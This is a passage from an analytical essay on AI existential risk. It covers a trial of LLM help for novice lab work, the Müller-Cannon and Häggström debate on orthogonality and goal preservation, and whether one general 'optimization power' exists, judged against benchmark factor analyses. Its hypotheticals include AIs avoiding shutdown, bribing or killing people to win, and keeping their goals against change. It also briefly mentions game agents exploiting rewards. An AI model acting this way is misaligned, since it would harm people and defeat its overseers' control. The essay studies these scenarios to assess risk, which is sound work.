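A randomized trial gives unusually direct evidence about the gap between the knowledge a model contains and what people can do with it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would help them with work that resembles the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

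The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without instruction from the staff. The models did not have the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

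The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four people with AI assistance (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five people without it (6.6%). On this measure, access to models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave novices no detectable advantage.

With so few successes, the comparison can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The success rate with AI was an estimated 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how rarely people succeeded, a study of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

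Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. With AI assistance, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistance would multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

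The records of what participants did help explain why the effect wasn't larger. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, errors that novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

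This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, because strong performance on written tests did not translate into a comparable improvement in what novices could do in a laboratory. But the trial is a poor guide to later models. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the main weaknesses participants encountered, and that people may become better at using AI. They caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

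The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. They also worked without expert colleagues or automated equipment, either of which might make AI advice more useful. The trial therefore didn't measure how much a model would help a trained biologist or what a model could do with a robotic laboratory.

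We also cannot assume that the gap between knowing what to do and doing it is equally large in other fields. In the trial, a person had to understand the model's advice and carry it out by hand. A model that attacks a computer network can act on its own output and immediately see whether it worked, so the gap is much smaller.

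## Whether one notion can serve every premise

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of what they consider the standard argument for existential risk from AI, provided that "intelligence" means one thing in the premise about control and another in the orthogonality thesis. They therefore think the argument equivocates, and that a new term would help only if both premises were true under a single meaning of it.

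To show the problem, they label the two senses. The letter *g* marks general intelligence, or humanlike ability across virtually all domains, and *i* marks instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given goals. The argument then becomes:

1. Superintelligent (*g*) AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence (*i*) can go with any goals.

Therefore, superintelligent (*g*, *i*) AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

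In the schematic argument, X would have to stand for general intelligence in the premise about control and for instrumental intelligence in the premise about goals.

Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for the instrumental part, and the rest might still restrict the machine's goals. Similarly, typing is part of a secretary's job, and any typing speed can go with any attitude to deadlines, but it doesn't follow that an excellent secretary could have any attitude to deadlines.

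### Two attempts to repair the argument

Müller and Cannon first try using general intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then implies that a machine could outperform people at every kind of thinking and still have any goal. They see four ways this might happen. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them without revising them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

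Human behaviour shows that general intelligence makes such changes of goal possible, but not that it makes them unavoidable, since some brilliant people pursue a single ambition all their lives. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so refuting it would take an argument that no generally intelligent machine could keep a bad goal. Müller and Cannon claim only that the thesis would need substantial new arguments to become credible.

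Their other attempt uses instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their games but don't threaten humanity. Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for such a program to become dangerous. Better play wouldn't be enough, because it knows nothing about the world outside the board, or even about its own workings.

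### Stepping outside the game

Omohundro imagines a computer whose goal is to maximize its chess performance. After a lot of self-improvement, it realizes that more computing power, electricity and its own survival would help. Müller and Cannon add that it might study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to achieve its goal. They point out that the computer becomes dangerous only when it stops treating chess as a matter of moves on a board. They call this stepping out of a frame, which is the range of things a system treats as relevant to its problem.

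Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, and his problem of fighting and staying alive hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous machine would need the general's ability to move between different ways of framing a problem. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can recognize what is relevant to its task would fail to recognize that it should reflect on the task itself.

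Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, massively improved version of AlphaGo. On their reading of the standard argument, the system could realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and it could decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or to kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it supposedly could not think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is better to keep a promise than to break it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find no principled reason why the system could have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

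Replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" or "capability" does not answer this objection. An optimizer that searches only chess positions is harmless whatever we call it, but one that can plan around power supplies and human psychology understands much of what people use when they reconsider their aims.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since it can do any kind of thinking that people can, and that it would act on any goals it adopted, because in AI research a system's goals are what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, which he thinks may depend on its design. His main claim is that it would rarely revise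 them.

An agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now, as in Arbital's example of Gandhi and the murder pill. If a paperclip maximizer considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and will normally keep the one it has. Häggström uses this to explain how a machine could be fully able to question its goal and still not change it.

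In one exception Häggström describes, a more powerful AI captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this might not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory motivated partly by the prospect of making agents immune to blackmail.

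*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, contains more cases of this kind. They are counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in every environment. They do not affect a weak version, which says that almost every such combination is possible in some environment.

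Even in the Kebnekaise case, the maximizer gives up its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve one goal or another, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental.

He also distinguishes two things that Müller and Cannon might mean when they say that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program. They might mean that it can't consider whether a claim is true, which would be wrong, because a superintelligence can consider anything that people can. Or they might mean that it can't conclude that the claim is true. That isn't always a defect, since the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

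One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the program's own utility, and the program cares only about winning at Go, the claim is false when the killing wouldn't affect how many games it wins. If "utility" means the balance of pleasure over pain, the program could easily discover that killing everyone would reduce that balance. Häggström thinks it would then answer, in effect, "so what", since it can believe what people believe about suffering without caring about it.

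### More means or a different end

Häggström's reply suggests that the line Müller and Cannon consider arbitrary falls between considering more plans and revising the final goal used to compare them. Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves, and the best of them gives it a 60% chance of winning. If it can also consider renting more computers before it moves, and this would raise its chance to 70%, renting them is the better plan. Leaving aside the time and computation spent searching, more options can never make the best available plan worse by the program's own standard, so a program whose goal is to win has a reason to widen its search. It could also consider a plan to abandon that goal, but the plan would score badly because the program would still evaluate it by the chance of winning.

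Müller and Cannon's own examples mostly involve more means to the same end. Their general gives up a battle to win the war, which is the goal throughout. Their adult lets a child win at chess so that both players enjoy themselves, but this adult probably cared more from the start about the child's enjoyment than about winning. Another adult might step back from the game in the same way and decide to play hard, so that the child learns how to lose.

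Widening the frame still creates one problem that a search for means can't solve. A goal that concerns only positions on a chessboard doesn't determine whether a win bought with a bribe counts, or whether it matters if the opponent is alive. Two programs could make identical moves and still treat these cases differently once they began to consider the outside world. A system that looks beyond the board therefore needs a wider goal, which its old goal doesn't determine. Müller and Cannon are right that widening the frame takes more than a better search. But the wider goal need not be more humane, since "win by superior play" and "win by any means" both extend the original.

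The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure. This use of "goal" is consistent, but it makes the orthogonality thesis too easy to defend, because we could explain any change of goal by assuming a deeper one. The important question is then whether anyone could build a highly capable machine without such a deeper goal.

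Müller answered some similar objections on LessWrong, where he comments as VCM. He suggested that purely instrumental intelligence would be "very limited". He also wrote that generality comes in degrees, and that the fairly high degree needed for existential risk would exclude orthogonality. He restates the dilemma here but does not explain how generality would change a system's goals.

Müller also conceded that he and Cannon have no theory of how goals relate to one another, and he left open whether an agent must keep some goals fixed to judge anything at all. If so, all reflection depends on at least one goal that the agent doesn't revise, as Häggström's argument assumes. Müller said they were assuming that reflection on goals doesn't give random results, but he wondered whether a machine's conclusions would resemble human morality. He also accepted that the argument might not need the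 premise that a superintelligence would definitely be out of control, though dropping it would change the argument's structure. Many people would find a substantial chance of losing control alarming enough.

In *Fully autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might change its final goal. He thinks writers who rule this out rely on questionable assumptions about goals and values. But he also asks how confident we can be that the principles such an AI chooses will include respect for human beings, and he doesn't conclude that it would be safe.

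### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Häggström's reply depends on an agent judging the future by its current goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so not pursuing that goal isn't irrational.

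In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic retells an example from Rhyss and two other philosophers. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. By the next day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, and she leaves it unfinished. The philosophers hold that she is never instrumentally irrational. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent it.

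The disagreement is about which values the agent uses to judge the future. Another participant expresses the two possibilities as formulas, where *V*₀ is the agent's present values, *V*ₜ is its values at time *t*, and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at that time. If the agent maximized the expected total of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times, it would try to keep its values, because a later self with different values would do less for the present ones. If it instead maximized the expected total of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), judging each moment by the values it will have then, it would have no such reason to resist change. The participant points out that it would prefer to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy.

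I think the critic is right about agents that use their present goals to choose between futures, as the paperclip maximizer is usually assumed to do. But rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will work this way. Rhyss accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals, and doesn't claim that they will abandon them. So Häggström's mechanism is best read as a claim about one important kind of agent. If real systems work differently, their goals may be less stable, but Müller and Cannon would still need a reason to expect those goals to change for the better.

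### If there are moral truths

Häggström admits that one possibility would defeat most of his reply, and he calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It combines three claims:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Moral cognitivism, in the form he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- Moral internalism, again in a strong form: any such agent that knows what it is must act accordingly.

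If all three were true, we could expect a paperclip maximizer to abandon its goal once it became intelligent enough. Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because he assumed that a machine could have a stable final goal of making paperclips. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't claim to refute it. He concludes that the Tall Order lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. For example, if someone gives the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, thinks it would eliminate the danger, and otherwise puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, their overall estimate should be 7%.

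But even a machine that found and followed the true morality might not spare us. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't endorse that position. Häggström mentions a possibility Bostrom discusses, that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

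Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Armstrong. As a superintelligence reflects, its goals might settle at one of several stable end points. The orthogonality thesis suggests that almost any goal could be an end point, while the Tall Order suggests that there is only one. If there were a few, designers would have to find out which are good for people and start the machine with goals close enough to one of those.

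Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that moral internalism gives less protection than it seems to. An internalist can deny that a paperclip maximizer truly understands goodness without implying that the machine is impossible, a point also found in Arbital's discussion of internalism. Dung compares the machine to people who understand morality but are unmoved by it. Some internalists say that such people use moral words without making moral judgements. To get the protection that the Tall Order is supposed to give, we would have to believe that intelligence by itself produces full moral judgement, including the motivation.

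The Tall Order combines respectable views, but philosophers can hold one without the others. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. The Tall Order also requires stronger versions of these views than many of their supporters accept.

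Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and that moral reasoning is a different matter. Müller seems to read the thesis differently. He wrote that, as he and Cannon interpret it, the thesis implies that a system cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. The risk argument doesn't need a thesis that strong.

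A better objection is that learning may tie ability to values. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that sensitivity to morally relevant facts and sensitivity to other facts may depend on each other as they develop. Dung replies that moral ability still doesn't bring moral motivation. This reply works if Railton means only the ability to recognize what is right. It works less well if responding to suffering involves caring about it, because a machine that learned to respond to suffering might also learn to care about it. Railton doesn't claim, however, that every superintelligence would be moral.

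*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the start. This is a good reason to doubt that we will ever see intelligence without values. But an organism's values may include little concern for others, as a tiger's include little concern for deer.

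### Putting the new words into both premises

When Müller and Cannon describe the decision theory behind instrumental intelligence, they write that higher intelligence is "a matter of optimisation power", meaning success at maximizing a given reward in more environments. They would therefore treat "optimization power" as another name for instrumental intelligence and ask the same question about frames.

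If we define optimization power by success at a single task, AlphaZero has a lot of it, and it could have been just as good at losing if its designers had rewarded losses. The premise that any amount of optimization power can go with almost any goal then seems true, but the premise about control fails, as it did for skill at chess. If we instead define optimization power by success in a wide range of environments, the premise about control becomes plausible, because a system with enough of it could plan around human resistance. Müller and Cannon will then say that a system with so broad a view would question its goals.

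This definition at least gives "optimization power" the same meaning in both premises, which removes the equivocation they said made the argument invalid. The dilemma becomes a factual question about whether systems that can optimize so widely keep their goals. The dilemma may also move to a different premise. A system scores highly as an optimizer for paperclips only if it keeps producing outcomes with many paperclips. If every sufficiently general system soon stopped pursuing paperclips, none would have lasting optimization power of this kind, and the doubtful premise would be that people can build a system that has it.

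"Capability" does a little better because it can include moral reasoning without including moral motivation. We can grant that a highly capable system would outperform every philosopher at evaluating goals if set to do so. Granting this gives Müller and Cannon the general intelligence they require for the premise about control. Whether the system would evaluate its own final goal unprompted, and change it as a result, is a separate question about what it tends to do.

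On this usage, the argument also needs less than the full orthogonality thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the weaker premise that training a very intelligent and capable system that is very good at reasoning from ends to means doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. To refute this premise, a critic would have to show that high capability reliably produces goals that are safe for people, and does so before the system can do serious harm. Showing that a few strange goals are unstable would no longer be enough.

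The drawback of "capability" is that we can't infer from the word alone that a system will plan beyond its task. Someone who uses it in the premise about control must specify abilities that would matter in a conflict, as Carlsmith does, and then give evidence that people can build systems with those abilities.

Müller and Cannon concede more here than their conclusion suggests. They write that the main issue we face is "highly capable instrumental AI", which could do significant damage if people design or use it badly. They think this may be a catastrophic risk, a category that includes very large and lasting harm short of human extinction, but they don't attribute that risk to general superintelligence. Karnofsky and Dung both think AI could plausibly overpower humanity without being a superintelligence. If they are right, the harm Müller and Cannon concede could extend to the loss of human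 control, and the argument would no longer need their notion of general intelligence.

Dung sees some evidence that goals and ability are independent in the way reinforcement learning trains AI systems to maximize a reward. Developers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward they specify, with some exceptions, such as rewards that come too rarely. Systems that play video games sometimes collect points in ways their designers neither intended nor foresaw, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely, while the reward they learned to maximize stays the same.

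This is a small, real case of a system widening its means without revising its end, but it doesn't settle the dispute. These systems act only within their games and can't think about whether points are worth having. A system may also learn goals that differ from the reward its developers specified. Dung leaves open whether developers could use an equally wide variety of rewards to train a system that can solve complex problems throughout the real world. If only some rewards can produce such broad ability, then ability restricts goals to some extent, though the remaining goals might still be bad for people.

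## Whether there is a single general ability to steer outcomes

The machines in this dispute have broad ability, and the phrase "optimization power" makes that breadth sound easy to achieve. It suggests something like horsepower, and an engine with more horsepower pulls any load harder. If optimization power works like that, a system with more of it will be better at steering laboratories, markets and elections alike. But it could instead be like athletic ability, which a weightlifter and a marathon runner both have, although neither could do the other's sport. Critics say that the risk argument assumes something like horsepower, and that its defenders have to show that it exists.

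Suppose we test two systems on breaking into computers, persuading people and designing machines. The first hits a target of 1 in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) in machine design and does no better than the baseline in the other two domains, so it has 24 bits, all in one domain. The second hits a target of 1 in 2⁸ (256) in every domain. If the domains are independent, the chance of doing that well in all three is 1/256³, or 1 in 2²⁴, so the second system also has 24 bits in total.

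We can't tell from the total which of them could overcome human resistance. Only the all-rounder could if that took at least 6 bits in every domain, and only the machine designer could if it took one invention worth 20 bits.

We can sometimes compare systems without a single scale. A system with 10 bits in every domain is ahead of the all-rounder however we weight the domains. So "far more optimization power than humans have" is clear enough when a machine leads people in every relevant domain, but unclear when it leads in some and trails in others.

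### A formula with breadth built in

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter dealt with this by making breadth part of the definition. In their wording, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote, intelligence is an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

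Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is any computable environment that gives the agent observations and rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over all such environments, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

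The formula favours breadth, but a specialist can still outscore a broader agent. If there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 4 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. An all-rounder that gets a reward of 0.3 in each scores about 0.07. A specialist that gets full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.03, but if its one environment were the simplest, it would score 0.125 and beat the all-rounder.

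The weights also depend on the programming language. If an environment's shortest program is 10 bits longer in another language, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024. And no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate an exact score.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that no agent could be good at everything computable. They appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. They add that an agent spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

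This objection is weaker against the formula than against the slogan. The theorem concerns averages that weight all possible problems equally, but Legg and Hutter's weights are very unequal. Because the weights add up to a finite total, an agent could get most of the available score from a finite number of environments and ignore the rest.

A more serious limitation is that an agent could in principle earn a high score with a separate program for each of a great many environments. It would score the same as an agent with one method that worked equally well in all of them. Legg and Hutter define what it means for a system to be broadly capable, but their definition doesn't settle whether broad capability in actual systems comes from one source, so that improving the source improves everything.

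### Minds, tools and economies

Hanson doubts that there is a single general ability to steer outcomes. In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, he compared hoping for a general theory of intelligence to hoping for a general theory of betterness, which would let its discoverer improve anything at all. Nobody expects a theory of betterness, because good tea and good cars have little in common except that people like them. Hanson takes "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all of these tasks better than people, but not that one discovery will suddenly make machines better at all of them.

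A commenter on Hanson's blog objected that he was attacking an absurd idea of his own making. The objection has some merit, because mental tasks could share machinery in a way that tea and cars don't. Most mental tasks involve memory, search and learning from mistakes. But Hanson and his critics disagree about how much machinery these tasks share, and the comparison with tea and cars can't settle that.

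Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about a similar case in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools for improving tools are extraordinarily good. It plans to keep improving them privately until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

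This answer is a large concession, since it means ordinary improvements to tools would not be enough. The disagreement is about whether AI research could produce an innovation of that size in one place. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a scenario that Hanson doubts. A small team with one AI system and tiny resources by world standards finds a big innovation in AI software architecture, and the team and its system then improve very quickly. If ability consists of many separate skills, an innovation in one would leave most of the others unchanged, and a small team would stay behind the rest of the world in nearly everything.

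Yudkowsky's best evidence for a broad source of ability is the human species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Evolution never selected people for building dams or flying to the moon, yet they have done both. Something in the human brain evidently carries over from the tasks it evolved for to tasks no one had faced before.

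In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), the philosopher Magnus Vinding accepts that human abilities are impressive but attributes them much less to individual minds. He distinguishes a mind's cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals, and argues that the latter depends mostly on tools, accumulated knowledge and the division of labour. For example, no single person could make a modern computer from raw materials, but the economy can because millions of people each know a small part of the process. Ridley's *Collective intelligence* (2011) similarly argues that individual intelligence is not the key to human achievement.

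If Vinding is right, the argument for AI risk should compare machines with whole economies rather than with individual people. A machine that surpassed every individual would still have to surpass an economy and its equipment, and that would take far more than a better mind.

Chalmers responded to related arguments from Francis Heylighen, who worried that AI would lack the embodiment that human intelligence depends on, and Chris Nunn, who had the same worry about culture. Chalmers replied that if embodiment and culture are crucial, people can build them in. A machine can have a body, other intelligent systems around it and access to human culture. This answers the claim that machines can't have what people have, but it doesn't fully answer Vinding, because everyone who might oppose a machine can use the economy's tools too.

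Hanson instead used collective ability to argue that Chalmers's conclusion, that there will be far-greater-than-human intelligence, was too weak to matter. He thought rising IQ scores and cultural growth would produce such intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That would be a remarkable change, but far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human, and he saw no reason to expect culture to close such a gap within centuries.

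In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes a division of labour among many AI services, in which each performs a bounded task and some develop new services. To build a bridge, a company might use one service to propose designs, another to check them for weaknesses and a third to estimate the cost. Together the services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, although no single service would have general ability or pursue a goal of its own in the world.

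Drexler's proposal shows that broad ability need not belong to one agent, but someone could still build such an agent. A program that pursued a goal by calling on all the services would have their combined abilities. Competition gives people a reason to build it, since a program that can arrange the whole bridge project saves them from coordinating the services themselves. The existence of specialized services doesn't show that people would keep them separate, which depends on design and incentives.

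### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even humans are not general. They say that evolution prepared people for tasks that mattered to survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, seems good at chess because we compare him with other people, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

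Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

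The risk argument needs neither standard. A brain might be able to learn something with unlimited time but not before an opponent acts. Most of the possible tasks that people can't do, such as memorizing an endless table of random digits, would never matter in a conflict. If a machine were far better than people at the tasks that did matter, it would be no less dangerous because both were bad at nearly all the others.

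The argument for building specialists is more relevant. A system with limited resources can usually do better at one task if it doesn't have to learn unrelated ones, and training on several tasks can make performance worse when they compete for the same capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a program that greatly improved predictions of protein structure by concentrating on that problem. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will match a specialist at either task.

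They allow for an exception, which is that a broad system might keep up with specialists if it specialized internally. Some large models already use only a subset of their parameters for each input. People dealing with such a system from outside still face one machine with many skills, and its internal division of work doesn't make it easier to control.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a very broad goal for AI research, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. It is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A machine that could quickly learn to outdo people at hacking, persuasion or engineering, whichever it needed, would have the kind of ability that worries defenders of the risk argument, even if it never had all these skills at once. Goldfeder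 and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that one system will be best at everything, but those reasons don't show that a general ability to steer outcomes must stay small if that ability is the speed of learning.

### What one number explains

Test results offer some evidence about how abilities are correlated in current systems. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme hypotheses. In the first, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, so a model's score in mathematics doesn't help predict how well it follows instructions. In the second, a single general ability accounts for everything the scores have in common, and the rest is noise.

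Researchers can compare these hypotheses by scoring each model on each test and finding the weighted total of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Psychologists have used methods of this kind since Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. With six tests, the best total would account for about one sixth of the variation in a large sample if the tests were unrelated, and all of it if the models' scores had the same order and relative spacing on every test.

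In three 2026 papers, a single factor explains most of the variation in AI models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, although up to three factors did better than chance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for creativity, with one factor explaining 81.5% of the variation among 83 models in six creative domains, and 81.4% when story writing is left out. By comparison, the leading factor in human mental tests typically explains 40% to 60%.

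In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked at how the pattern changes over time. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variation in scores. Some of this is progress, since early models do badly on all the tests and later ones do well. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the component still explained 77%, so models that scored well for their date on one test usually scored well for their date on the others.

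Krakauer also used four of the benchmarks to compare models from three periods. The share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next group, and to 64% for models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. He suggests that general ability is giving way to more varied kinds of ability.

The evidence for this decline is weak. The last group contains only four models, so the leading component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the change statistically. Models from the same period also differ less in overall quality, which weakens the correlations between tests even if nothing else has changed. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who is the best player in a professional basketball league, because everyone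 in it is tall. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single growing sample, the leading component never explained less than 90% of the variation.

Krakauer finds further signs of specialization after subtracting the general component from the five core benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, and the average is −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When all the tests contribute about equally to the general component, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its general level on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −0.25, almost exactly what he found. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics is positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which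 may reflect a real difference between kinds of skill.

Other studies also find structure beneath the general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor on a Hugging Face leaderboard, but two knowledge-dependent benchmarks had something in common beyond that factor. An earlier analysis of 29 models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51. Finding several related factors therefore does not always conflict with finding one general factor, because the same scores may support a general factor with narrower ones beneath it.

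How well a model's overall level predicts its score on a given task depends heavily on the mix of tests. *DEPART* (2026) compares models across languages. In tests of language understanding, differences between models account for 66.7% of the variation in scores, so a model that is strong on one test tends to be strong on another. In another group of tasks, the combination of model and benchmark matters more than the model's overall level. A model's overall level typically differs from the average by about 6 percentage points, but its score on a particular benchmark typically shifts by about another 12 points, up or down, depending on how well the benchmark suits it. Someone who knew only the model's overall level would often be wrong about how it would do on a given task.

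The research organization Epoch AI builds the single-ability hypothesis into its Capabilities Index. The index gives each model one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 1, the expected score is about 73%.

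This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It also means that two models with the same number should get the same score on every benchmark, and Epoch treats any difference as error. The index is a convenient summary if models differ mainly in one way, but a rise in the index is not evidence that they do, because Epoch assumes this when calculating it.

### Why models can differ in one way and still be uneven

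A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. Suppose every model is superhuman at arithmetic and hopeless at reading maps, and models that are better at one are also slightly better at the other. One factor could then explain all the variation between models, even though each model's abilities would be extremely uneven by human standards.

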